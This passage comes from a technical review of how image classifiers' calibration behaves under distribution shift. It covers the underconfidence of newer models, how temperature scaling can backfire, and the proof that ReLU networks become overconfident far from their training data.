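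### The 2021 comparison of 180 models

Minderer and colleagues compared 180 classifiers from 16 families, where a family is one design and training recipe, usually in several sizes. Two of the newest families, the Vision Transformer (ViT) and the MLP-Mixer, don't use convolutions, the small sliding filters on which ResNets are built. Both cut the image into square patches. A ViT lets every patch exchange information with every other through attention, while the MLP-Mixer uses fully connected layers instead.

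On ImageNet-C, calibration error rose with corruption severity, but more slowly for ViT and the MLP-Mixer than for the other families. This was still true after temperature scaling on clean images. Because that scaling gives every model roughly the same calibration error before corruption, the remaining differences reflect how far confidence lags behind falling accuracy.

Within a model family, larger models tended to be somewhat worse calibrated on clean images, much as Guo and colleagues had reported in 2017. Under shift, the larger models were better calibrated in most families.

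The models that were well calibrated on clean data were also the best calibrated on shifted data, whereas Ovadia and colleagues found that good calibration on clean data does not usually carry over. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Ovadia and colleagues compared different methods on the same network, while the 16 model families differ in almost everything.

Minderer and colleagues then tested whether size or pretraining could explain the differences between families, partly by comparing versions of BiT, a family of enlarged ResNets, pretrained on different amounts of data. Neither explained the differences fully, so they concluded that architecture is a major determinant of calibration. This evidence isn't enough to support that conclusion, because each family also has its own training recipe, which could explain the remaining differences.

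### ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A

Hekler and colleagues used 97 shifted test sets. Of these, 95 come from ImageNet-C, which applies 19 types of corruption at five severities each. The other two contain unaltered photographs.

ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 photographs that researchers collected years after the original ones, following the same procedure. Classifiers are still less accurate on them. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, tested 13 networks on both sets, and every one lost between 9 and 12 percentage points of accuracy.

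ImageNet-A is much harder. Its 7,500 photographs were chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. In tests by Pinto and colleagues, accuracy ranged from 11% for a ResNet-50 variant to 61% for the largest ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional network that borrows many design choices from transformers.

ImageNet-A is a biased test for comparing architectures because it contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. If a model gets every image wrong, the gap in each bin is the bin's mean confidence, so the ECE equals the model's average confidence. A ResNet-50 must therefore look very poorly calibrated on ImageNet-A, and networks that resemble it will look worse than networks that make different mistakes.

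### Models that start out underconfident

Hekler and colleagues chose six published models, one of each kind, and divided them into an older and a newer group.

| Model | Design | Training before the final stage on ImageNet | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | none | older |
| Swin-S3-B | transformer with attention inside small windows | none | older |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | ImageNet-21k, with labels | older |
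| ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | ImageNet-22k, with labels | newer |
| BEiT-B/16 | transformer | ImageNet-22k, filling in hidden patches, then with labels | newer |
| EVA-S/14 | transformer | ImageNet-22k, filling in hidden patches | newer |

ImageNet-21k and ImageNet-22k are two names for what is essentially the same collection, about 14 million photographs in nearly 22,000 classes.

On clean images the newer models were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for ViT. The older models were overconfident, as expected from the 2017 finding, while the newer ones were underconfident. The result held with 15, 25 and 50 bins.

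Under corruption, the older models' ECE rose with every step in severity, as it had in 2019. The newer models also lost accuracy, but their ECE fell. The pattern was similar on real photographs. From ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, the newer models' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older models' rose by 0.016 to 0.051. On ImageNet-A, the older models' calibration got much worse, while the newer models' ECE hardly changed and ConvNeXt's improved slightly.

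### Underconfidence as a margin

Shift usually makes accuracy fall faster than confidence, so an underconfident model first becomes better calibrated, then overconfident as the shift grows. A falling ECE on these test sets therefore doesn't mean that the models' uncertainty estimates improved.

Take two invented models with the same accuracy at every level of shift. On clean images one is underconfident by 0.09 and the other overconfident by 0.04. Suppose that, compared with clean images, the confidence of both falls short of the drop in accuracy by 0.04 under mild shift, 0.09 under strong shift and 0.14 under severe shift. The signed gaps are then:

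| | Clean | Mild | Strong | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of both models | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Underconfident model | −0.09 | −0.05 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| Overconfident model | +0.04 | +0.08 | +0.13 | +0.18 |
| Either model, recalibrated on clean images | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.09 | +0.14 |

Shift raises confidence relative to accuracy in the same way for both models, which differ only in their initial calibration. The model that starts underconfident looks perfectly calibrated under strong shift because the shift has offset its initial underconfidence.

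The last row shows why recalibration can increase the calibration gap under shift. Temperature scaling on clean images closes the gap between confidence and accuracy for both models. This removes one model's overconfidence, but also the other's underconfidence, which would have offset some of the overconfidence that shift causes. Let $u$ be the underconfidence on clean images and $s$ how much more accuracy falls than confidence under shift. The gap under shift is $|s - u|$ without recalibration and $s$ with it, so recalibration does harm when $s > u/2$. For a model that starts out overconfident by $o$, the gap is $o + s$ without recalibration and $s$ with it, so recalibration always helps.

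Temperature scaling changes some confidences more than others, whereas this arithmetic assumes that it adds the same amount to all of them. In a two-class problem, a temperature of 0.8 raises a confidence of 0.70 to 0.74 but one of 0.95 only to 0.975. Shifted images produce more middling confidences, so the correction can be larger on them than on the clean images used to fit the temperature.

Hekler and colleagues found the same pattern. They fitted four recalibration methods on a random tenth of ImageNet's validation images and tested on the rest. On clean images, the newer models improved the most. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 and ViT's from 0.038 to 0.021. On heavily corrupted images, all four methods worsened EVA's calibration. Temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5. Recalibration worsened EVA's calibration even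 on ImageNet-V2. It still helped ConvNeXt on ImageNet-V2 but not on ImageNet-A. ResNet and ViT, which were overconfident before recalibration, improved on both sets, though less on ImageNet-A.

The newer models were more robust in one respect. Even after recalibration removed their margin, their ECE under severe shift stayed below that of the older models. In reliability diagrams, they also moved only slightly toward overconfidence, while the older models moved further. A margin alone can't explain this, because the two models in the invented example end up identical after recalibration. Minderer and colleagues had similarly found that ViT and the MLP-Mixer kept their advantage after temperature scaling.

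An appendix to their study had already described the same pattern in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, a convolutional network trained partly on labels assigned by another network. It was underconfident on clean images, and its calibration appeared to improve under shift. Temperature scaling removed this effect. The pattern therefore predates the models of the 2020s, although Hekler and colleagues showed that it had become common among them.

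### A second set of measurements

Pinto and colleagues did not set out to study underconfidence, but their tables are a useful check because they cover more models and two further shifts. One is ImageNet-R, the set of paintings, toys and tattoos, and the other is ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings. These are the ECE values, in percent, for four of their networks:

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch |
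|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 1.40 | 4.71 | 5.21 | 22.89 | 13.02 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 2.87 | 2.91 | 2.57 | 8.28 | 8.85 |
| Swin-B | 8.40 | 4.92 | 2.18 | 8.77 | 7.75 |
| BiT-R50x1 | 3.49 | 8.49 | 15.50 | 42.94 | 24.87 |

Swin-B's accuracy falls from left to right, from 84.7% to 45.1%. Its ECE first drops to a quarter of its clean value and then rises again, as it does for the underconfident model in the invented example. This suggests that Swin-B starts out underconfident, but Pinto and colleagues do not report the sign of its calibration error. Swin-B could instead have started out overconfident and then lost confidence faster than accuracy, though accuracy usually falls faster than confidence under shift.

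ViT-B/16 had the lowest ECE on clean images but the second highest on each of the last three sets. This seems to contradict Minderer and colleagues, who found that the best-calibrated models on clean data were also the best calibrated under shift. Much of the conflict probably arises because rankings by ECE alone don't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. A high ECE on clean data suggests poor calibration under shift if it comes from overconfidence, as it probably does for BiT, but a model that is very underconfident on clean data can lose a lot of accuracy before it becomes overconfident.

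The ECE also gives an estimate of how much less confidence fell than accuracy. This estimate treats the ECE as the size of the signed gap between the two, which is about right when most bins are off in the same direction, and assumes that Swin-B went from underconfident to overconfident. Between ImageNet and ImageNet-A, Swin-B's accuracy fell by 35 points and its confidence by about 17 points less. ViT-B/16's accuracy fell by 54 points and its confidence by 21 to 24 points less, depending on whether it was slightly overconfident or underconfident on ImageNet. In proportion to the accuracy lost, the two models are similar. ViT-B/16 ended up much worse calibrated because it lost more accuracy and had almost no initial underconfidence to offset the difference. ConvNeXt-B did better than both. Its accuracy fell by 33 points and its confidence by 5 to 11 points less.

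The ConvNeXt-B row also calls for caution, because its clean ECE of 2.87% is less than a third of the 9.4% that Hekler and colleagues measured. Both teams took their models from the public library timm, and both describe a ConvNeXt-B pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection. Binning can't explain the gap, since Pinto and colleagues got 2.82% with an adaptive version of the metric. The accuracies, 85.5% and 86.2%, suggest that the two teams used different versions of the model or different input sizes.

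When Pinto and colleagues changed only the image preprocessing for BiT-R50x1, its accuracy rose from 74.0% to 80.1%, and its ECE on ImageNet-V2 fell from 8.49% to 1.75%. Results from one ConvNeXt checkpoint with one preprocessing method may therefore not hold for another checkpoint.

### Architecture, pretraining or regularization

Hekler and colleagues write that they describe the underconfidence but do not explain it, and that separating the possible causes would take large-scale training experiments. The existing evidence still favors some explanations over others, if we consider a model's confidence on clean images separately from how much more slowly its confidence falls than its accuracy under shift.

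Architecture does not explain well how a model is calibrated before shift. ConvNeXt is convolutional and BEiT and EVA are transformers, yet all three were underconfident. Swin's calibration got worse under shift in the version Hekler and colleagues tested, which was trained on ImageNet alone, but at first improved in the pretrained version Pinto and colleagues tested.

*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2023) made a more direct comparison between a ConvNeXt-B and a ViT-B/16 trained on labeled images and versions of the same two designs trained with CLIP, which matches photographs to their captions. On both ImageNet and ImageNet-R, the models trained on labels were slightly underconfident and the CLIP models were overconfident. The training data and objective thus affected calibration more than the choice between convolutions and attention. But the CLIP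 models never trained on ImageNet's labels and were about 18 percentage points less accurate on its test images, so the comparison changes several things at once.

The same study found, contrary to Minderer and colleagues, that ConvNeXt was better calibrated than ViT among the models trained on labels, and that the CLIP models were poorly calibrated. Vishniakov and colleagues attribute the first difference to the earlier study having only older convolutional networks to compare with. On CLIP, they point out that they used models from the OpenCLIP project, while the earlier study used OpenAI's.

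In *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) measured the calibration of 523 ImageNet classifiers on clean images. ViTs trained with certain recipes were better calibrated than every other kind of network, but ViTs trained with other recipes were not, even when the amount of training data was similar. Across all models, ECE had almost no correlation with accuracy or size. Within a single family the correlation was often strong, but positive in some families and negative in others.

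Hekler and colleagues lean toward pretraining as the explanation, at least for robustness under shift. But their ViT was pretrained on the same large ImageNet collection as ConvNeXt and was overconfident. The CLIP models that Vishniakov and colleagues tested were trained on 400 million images and were also overconfident, so pretraining on many images is not enough to produce the margin.

Regularization explains the margin best, and one technique, label smoothing, does so almost by definition. Ordinary training asks the network to give the true class a probability of 1. Label smoothing with strength $\alpha$ asks for a little less and spreads the remainder evenly over all $K$ classes. If the true probability of class $k$ for some image is $\pi_k$, the training loss is then lowest when the network outputs

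$$p_k = (1 - \alpha)\,\pi_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a network that is right 86.2% of the time should have an average confidence of 0.9 × 0.862 + 0.0001 = 0.776. It would be underconfident by 0.086, close to the ECE of 0.094 that Hekler and colleagues found for ConvNeXt.

*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), which introduced ConvNeXt, reports training it with label smoothing and with Mixup and CutMix, which blend two training images and their labels. *Receptive Field Refinement for Convolutional Neural Networks Reliably Improves Predictive Performance* (2022) lists the original code's settings, which turned off Mixup and CutMix for the final stage on ImageNet but kept label smoothing at 0.1.

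Earlier work had already linked these techniques to lower confidence. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) found that label smoothing prevents overconfidence and can calibrate a network without temperature scaling. Lowering confidence improves calibration in an overconfident network but harms it if confidence falls too far. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) found that ensembles trained with Mixup were worse calibrated on clean data, because Mixup's blended labels lower confidence and averaging several networks lowers it further. Minderer and colleagues also attributed EfficientNet-NoisyStudent's underconfidence to label smoothing.

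This explanation is incomplete. The ConvNeXt-B that Pinto and colleagues tested was presumably also trained with label smoothing, but its ECE was far below 0.086. The formula applies to a network that fits its targets perfectly. Real networks also overfit, as Guo and colleagues found, and the extra confidence can offset some or all of the effect. How much a network overfits depends partly on when training stops. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that image classifiers vary so much in calibration because engineers watch the error rate and often continue training while the test loss rises. Galil and colleagues looked at the settings behind the best-calibrated ViTs and found no clear cause of their good calibration, though they concluded that advanced data augmentation was unlikely to be one.

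It is harder to explain why the newer models' calibration degrades less under shift. Architecture, pretraining and size could all contribute, and when a network loses less accuracy, its confidence doesn't have to fall as far to stay calibrated.

### What happened on skin images

Hekler and colleagues tested the robustness of four newer models outside ImageNet. They fine-tuned ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT on HAM10000, a set of 10,015 skin photographs showing seven kinds of lesion. They replaced each network's last layer, trained that layer alone, and then trained the whole network at a lower learning rate. They then degraded the test images with 15 kinds of corruption at five severities. Some of the corruptions, such as black corners, were specific to dermatology.

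On these images, calibration error rose along with classification error in every architecture, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, and the improvement under shift disappeared. Since the architectures had not changed, Hekler and colleagues concluded that the improvement had come from training, particularly extensive pretraining on images similar to the test images.

The experiment is strong evidence against architecture as the source, but it doesn't establish that pretraining is responsible. Fine-tuning replaced the layer that produces the probabilities and trained it with a new recipe, so there was no particular reason to expect the underconfidence from the ImageNet recipe to persist. The newer designs also kept some advantage under shift, where ConvNeXt had the lowest ECE of the four and BEiT's ECE rose the least.

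### Follow-ups in 2026

Studies from 2026 suggest that underconfident classifiers, and the trouble that temperature scaling causes them, are not limited to ImageNet. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-50 on brain scans, and both were mildly underconfident, with an average fitted temperature of 0.62. The ResNet-50 result is one more reason to look for the cause in training rather than architecture. The study tested only scans from the same source as the training data, where temperature scaling lowered the ECE from about 0.07 to 0.02 or less.

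*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) also tested chest X-ray models on data from another hospital. The temperatures fitted at the original hospital were between 0.75 and 0.82. At the new hospital, they improved ECE in only some cases and consistently raised the models' confidence in their wrong answers, which an average such as ECE can hide. For satellite images under cloud, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that a temperature fitted on clean images barely changed ECE at moderate severity and worsened it from severity 4 on.

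*TrustMix* (2026) proposes a recalibration method that is designed for shift but uses only clean data, and tests it on ImageNet-C at severity 5 with a ResNet-152 and a ViT-B/16. Its ECE on the corrupted images was the lowest or statistically tied for the lowest, and it stayed competitive on clean images. Its negative log-likelihood was not consistently better than that of other methods, so the improvement may be limited to the match between average confidence and accuracy. Neither network belongs to the group that Hekler and colleagues found underconfident. A ConvNeXt or an EVA would be a harder test, because the method would have to outperform no recalibration at all.

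## The proof that ReLU classifiers become certain far from their training data

The studies so far measured calibration on particular collections of shifted images. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) instead proves that a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 100% as one keeps scaling up almost any input, however well calibrated the classifier is on its test data. The proof needs only some geometry, and it also shows why temperature scaling can't solve the problem. The theorem does not apply directly to images, and many newer classifiers do not meet its assumptions.

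### Regions in which the network is affine

A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. For any given $x$, then, each hidden unit is either on and passes its input along unchanged, or off. Take a network with one hidden layer, weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, and offsets $b_1$ and $b_2$. Its logits are

$$f(x) = W_2\, \Sigma(x)\,(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $\Sigma(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. As long as the same units stay on, $\Sigma$ does not change, and the formula reduces to

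$$f(x) = Vx + a, \qquad V = W_2 \Sigma W_1, \qquad a = W_2 \Sigma b_1 + b_2.$$

A function of this form is affine, meaning linear plus a constant. Each row of $V$ gives the rates at which one class's logit changes with each input value. Adding layers lengthens the product but does not change the form.

A network with $N$ hidden units has at most $2^N$ on/off patterns, so its input space splits into finitely many regions, and the network is affine on each. Every region is also convex, meaning the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it, because each unit switches at a flat boundary. For a first-layer unit, the boundary is where its entry of $W_1x + b_1$ is zero. Once the first layer's pattern is fixed, the inputs to the second layer are affine in $x$, so the boundaries there are flat too, and the same argument applies to each later layer. Each region is therefore an intersection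 of at most $N$ half-spaces.

The description also covers leaky ReLU (which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant), convolutions, skip connections, and average and max pooling, so it applies to the ResNets in the 2019 benchmark.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem has one condition, which is that $V$ has no two identical rows in any region. If this holds, then for almost every input $x$ there is a class $k$ such that

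$$p_k(\alpha x) \to 1 \quad \text{as } \alpha \text{ grows without limit.}$$

Here $p_k$ is the softmax probability of class $k$, and $\alpha x$ is the input $x$ with every value multiplied by $\alpha$. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the input space, just as a line has zero area.

The points $\alpha x$ with $\alpha \geq 0$ form a ray from the origin. Each region is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points, so the ray cannot leave a region and come back. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.

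From then on, a single affine function gives all the logits. If $v_k$ is row $k$ of its matrix, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha \langle v_k, x \rangle + a_k$, where $\langle v_k, x \rangle$ is the sum of the products of their entries. The difference between two logits is

$$f_k(\alpha x) - f_l(\alpha x) = \alpha \langle v_k - v_l,\, x \rangle + a_k - a_l,$$

which is a straight line in $\alpha$.

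Let $k^*$ be the class with the largest $\langle v_k, x \rangle$. Two classes $k$ and $l$ can tie only if $\langle v_k - v_l, x \rangle = 0$. Because the rows differ, this equation holds only on a hyperplane through the origin. There are finitely many regions and pairs of classes, so these hyperplanes together have zero volume. For every other $x$, the lead of $k^*$ over each other class grows without limit.

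Write $\delta_l = \langle v_{k^*} - v_l, x \rangle$, which is positive, and $c_l = a_{k^*} - a_l$. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{f_{k^*}(\alpha x)}$ gives

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k^*} e^{-(\alpha \delta_l + c_l)}}.$$

Every term in the sum shrinks exponentially to zero as $\alpha$ grows, so the confidence quickly approaches 1.

This only requires the logits to keep changing at different rates, and the training data does not constrain those rates far away. The proof also does not depend on whether class $k^*$ is a sensible answer.

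### A one-dimensional example

A classifier with one input $x$ and two logits, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$, has two regions. For positive $x$ the logits are $x$ and 0, and for negative $x$ they are 0 and $-x$. The larger logit exceeds the other by $|x|$ in both regions, so the confidence is $1/(1 + e^{-|x|})$.

| $x$ | Confidence | Confidence with a temperature of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.550 |
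| 5 | 0.993 | 0.731 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.881 |
| 50 | 1.00000 | 0.99995 |

Suppose all the training data lay between −2 and 2. The classifier would be at most 88% confident within that range, but 99.995% confident at $x = 10$, where there was no training data.

Dividing the logits by a temperature of 5 lowers every confidence, but confidence still reaches 0.99995, at $x = 50$ instead of $x = 10$. In any ReLU classifier that meets the condition, no fixed temperature removes the effect, because a temperature $T$ only divides the top class's lead by $T$, and a lead that grows without limit still does so after the division.

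A confidence threshold does not help either. If a system rejects every prediction with a confidence below 0.999, it still accepts the example classifier's predictions at every $x$ beyond 6.9. Raising the threshold to 0.9999 moves that point to 9.2, and each additional nine moves it another 2.3. The system also rejects every input between −2 and 2, the only range where the classifier had training data.

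Hein and colleagues conclude more broadly that methods that work on the classifier's output cannot identify these inputs. The proof supports this for a fixed temperature and for a threshold on confidence. It doesn't rule out checking for logits far larger than any in the training data, which would catch the input at $x = 50$ in the example, where the logit is 25 times the largest one in training.

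### How often the condition holds

If two classes tied for the lead have identical rows in $V$, the gap between their logits stops growing. This happens in the example if the second logit is changed to $\text{ReLU}(2x)$. For negative $x$, both logits and both rows are then zero, so the confidence stays at 0.5 however negative $x$ becomes.

Hein and colleagues call the condition very mild and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it unless its output were constant. To test the prediction, they multiplied all the pixel values of random noise images by a growing factor and recorded the factor at which the network first reached 99.9% confidence, which it did in every trial. The table gives the median factor over 10,000 trials for networks trained on four sets of small images. The last column is for a variant in which they put the scaled images back into the valid range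 of pixel values.

| Trained on | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Share above 95% confidence back in the valid range |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN, photographed house numbers | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

The factors are not huge, and the one for MNIST is very small. One possible reason is that ReLU networks start to behave linearly close to their training data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) contains a proof that the output of a very wide two-layer ReLU network soon becomes linear along any direction from the origin outside the range of the training data. In experiments with other depths and widths, this happened almost immediately.

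Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, ran a similar test on several models trained on CIFAR-10, but started from CIFAR-100 photographs and moved away in random directions. The proof also covers these rays, because each one eventually stays inside a single convex region. Even models with low confidence on the original photograph ended up maximally confident.

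The two exceptions were Meinke and colleagues' own redesigned classifier and GOOD, a network trained to keep its confidence low around unrelated images. In every distant region they examined, all the units in GOOD's last hidden layer were off, so its logits were constant, as in the $\text{ReLU}(2x)$ example. The condition can therefore fail in a real trained network, though an unusual one. They point out that GOOD might still become overconfident in some direction they did not try.

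### Blurred and foggy images are not far away

The theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values lie between 0 and 1. An image whose brightest pixel is already at 1 cannot be scaled up. Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images.

The paper's experiment still gives some reason to worry about inputs within the valid pixel range. The last column of the table shows that nearly all the scaled noise images kept a confidence above 95% after their pixel values were clipped to between 0 and 1. These images are strange, however. Scaling a uniform noise image by 8.1 and then clipping it sets about 88% of its values to the maximum, which makes it almost entirely white. The high confidence on clipped images is an empirical finding and doesn't follow from the theorem.

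Common corruptions such as blur and fog don't move an image along a ray toward infinity. Blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbors, so it never produces a value outside the original range, and fog mostly reduces contrast. The theorem therefore doesn't predict a network's ECE on foggy photographs or explain why calibration got worse with severity in the 2019 benchmark. A network could satisfy the theorem and be perfectly calibrated on every corrupted image in ImageNet-C.

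Confidence usually goes down on shifted images. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested convolutional networks and transformers on eight data sets, including CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. They measured the shift by how well a small separate model could learn to tell the shifted data from the training data. The larger the shift, the closer the predictions came to a constant, which was roughly the best prediction a network could make without using its input. For a classifier, that constant is the frequency of each class in the training data, which on CIFAR-10 is 10% for every class.

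They traced this to a weakening signal inside the network. A trained network's weight matrices respond mainly to a few directions, and the features of familiar images lie largely along those directions. Features of shifted images align less with them, so they shrink from layer to layer until the constant offsets dominate the output. There are exceptions, such as images an attacker has deliberately altered.

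The finding that the networks become more cautious is compatible with the theorem, in which they become more certain, because the two concern different inputs. The theoretical analysis by Kang and colleagues assumes inputs with a length of at most 1, whereas the theorem concerns inputs whose length goes to infinity. An unfamiliar image within a bounded range can produce weak features, but multiplying it by a large enough number will still make them strong.

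Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, propose another way to reconcile the results. They limit the claim of unbounded growth to regression networks without normalization, partly because a softmax output cannot diverge. That limit is reasonable for regression, but it misses the problem for classifiers, because the failure that Hein and colleagues describe is a softmax probability approaching 1.

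More caution doesn't guarantee good calibration either, since the plain networks in the 2019 benchmark lost accuracy faster than confidence.

### Measured confidence on unrelated images and noise

Hein and colleagues also measured mean confidence on unscaled out-of-distribution inputs. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and a ResNet for the other datasets, all trained in the standard way with weight decay, which itself reduces overconfidence.

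For the MNIST network, the unrelated images came from data sets of handwritten letters and clothing, and from CIFAR-10 photographs converted to grayscale. For each of the other three networks, they included photographs of classrooms, ImageNet images from classes unlike those in CIFAR-10, and the test sets of the other two. Half of the noise images were random pixels, and half were training images with their pixels shuffled. All of them were blurred and stretched to full contrast.

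| Trained on | Own test images | Unrelated images, range over the sets | Noise | Noise altered to raise confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.492–0.821 | 0.463 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.980 | 0.722–0.732 | 0.720 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.738–0.800 | 0.825 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.531–0.592 | 0.614 | 1.000 |

All entries are mean confidences. A network that assigned every class equal probability when it had no basis for a prediction would have a mean confidence of 0.1 on the first three datasets and 0.01 on CIFAR-100.

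Confidence did fall on unfamiliar images, as Kang and colleagues would expect, but it stayed far above those values. The CIFAR-10 network classified 91.1% of its own test images correctly and was overconfident on them by only about 0.04. Its mean confidence on noise was still 0.825, higher than on any of the sets of unfamiliar photographs, even though noise is further from the training data in the everyday sense.

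The highest MNIST figure, 0.821, is the least alarming because it comes from the handwritten letters, and an O or an I can look just like a digit.

A threshold works badly here too, even without any scaling. If it is set so that 95% of a network's own test images pass, 81.8% of the noise images also pass for the CIFAR-10 network and 92.8% for the CIFAR-100 network. The figure is 32.5% for SVHN and practically zero for MNIST. As in the 2019 benchmark, results on MNIST are a poor guide to results on the other data sets.

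The last column shows the results of a worst-case search, in which Hein and colleagues changed each pixel of a noise image by up to 0.3 over 200 steps to raise the confidence. All four networks reached a mean confidence of 1.000, although the altered images still looked like noise and stayed within the valid range. Hein and colleagues also tried training against such images, which lowers the confidence on them, but the theorem's limit still holds.

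### Networks outside the theorem's assumptions

Many recent classifiers are not ReLU networks in the sense of the theorem. ViT and ConvNeXt, for example, use layer normalization and a smooth activation function called GELU, and ViT also uses attention. The known results differ for each of these components.

Some smooth activation functions, such as GELU and Swish, approach ReLU for large inputs, while others, such as tanh and the sigmoid, flatten out. In *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) proved that along any ray, the output of a ReLU network approaches a straight line and that of a tanh network approaches a constant. They add that the ReLU proof also works for Swish and almost all other variants of ReLU.

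The output of a GELU network can grow in both directions, even though a single GELU unit is flat on one side, because units with positive and negative input weights are active at opposite ends. Rocha and colleagues fitted a network of 64 GELU units to the curve $x^2$ between −3 and 3. It had 34 units with positive input weights and 30 with negative ones, and its output grew on both sides. The same thing happened in 14 of 15 networks of different widths. In the exception, all the input weights were positive, and the output returned to a constant on the left.

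These were regression experiments, but the last steps of the ReLU proof require only that the logits approach straight lines with different slopes. A GELU classifier without normalization should therefore also become certain far from its training data.

With tanh or sigmoid units, which are bounded, the logits level off. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) proves that they do so exponentially fast. The confidence therefore approaches a limit below 1, but that limit can be very close to 1 if the weights are large. If the example classifier's logits were $\tanh(x)$ and $\tanh(-x)$, their difference would approach 2 and the confidence 0.881. If the output weights were five times as large, the difference would approach 10 and the confidence 0.99995.

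Layer normalization has a similar effect. For each input separately, it subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so the values 1, 2, 3 and 100, 200, 300 come out the same. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, prove that confidence can tend to 1 only if one logit's lead over all the others grows to infinity. After layer normalization, all values stay bounded, including the logits, so no lead can grow that way. Batch normalization doesn't prevent this, because at prediction time it uses means and standard deviations fixed during training, so a huge input stays huge.

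In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) analyzed how training affects such networks when they are infinitely wide and trained on squared error, where exact formulas exist. Without layer normalization, some training set always makes the average output grow without limit. With a single normalization layer anywhere in the network, the average output stays bounded for every training set. Small real networks behaved the same way. Two-layer ReLU networks fitted to a sine wave, a line and a parabola continued in a straight line outside the data, and adding one normalization layer made them level off.

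They also show that no single bound on the logits covers all the weight settings that fit the training data equally well, even with layer normalization. The bound therefore depends on how training goes, and it may be large. A two-class network with logits bounded between −5 and 5 can still be 99.995% confident.

**Attention** falls outside the theorem because its weights depend on the input, so a network that uses it is not piecewise affine. Ziomek and colleagues extend their bound to architectures with attention, provided that the network begins with a linear layer followed by layer normalization. The argument by Rashid and colleagues is simpler and works whatever layers come before the normalization. It applies to ViT, which normalizes its features just before the final layer. ViT's confidence therefore can't tend to 1 along a ray, though the argument gives no useful upper bound on it.

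A deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several ReLU networks, can remain uncertain far from the training data. Each member becomes certain there, but different members may predict different classes. The ensemble's confidence therefore tends to the share of members that predict the most common class, so if ten networks split six to four, it would tend to 0.6.

In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) trained classifiers on two artificial problems with two classes and two input values. Nearly all the data lay within 30 units of the center, and the tests used points at a distance of 700 to 1,000. Ensembles of 20 ReLU networks gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 there, with almost no spread between members, and so did Monte Carlo dropout. Some other settings of network size and learning rate kept more spread, but those networks also tended to be less accurate.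 *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) describes Bayesian ReLU networks as less overconfident than ordinary ones far from the data, but still overconfident.

When Grefsrud and colleagues replaced ReLU with tanh, the probabilities far from the training data settled around 0.8 instead of 1, which fits the proofs about bounded units. They also varied wildly with a point's direction, so 0.8 measured the network's knowledge no better than 1 had. High confidence far from the data can be correct. In one of the two problems, the true probabilities become extreme toward the edge of the data, and the ReLU networks matched them almost perfectly there because their extrapolation happened to agree with the truth. In the other problem it did not.

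## Networks designed to stay uncertain far from their data

No fixed temperature or confidence threshold stops a ReLU classifier from becoming certain far from its training data. The remedies therefore change the network, its training or the way it turns logits into probabilities. Most aim to give each of the $K$ classes a probability close to $1/K$ far from the data, which is the right answer for an input that belongs to none of them.

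Giving every class equal probability is usually the wrong response to a foggy photograph of a dog. If a ten-class network classifies 70% of foggy photographs correctly, a confidence of 0.1 on them would be too low by 0.60. A method can therefore produce low confidence far from the training data without improving calibration under corruption.

### Radial basis function networks

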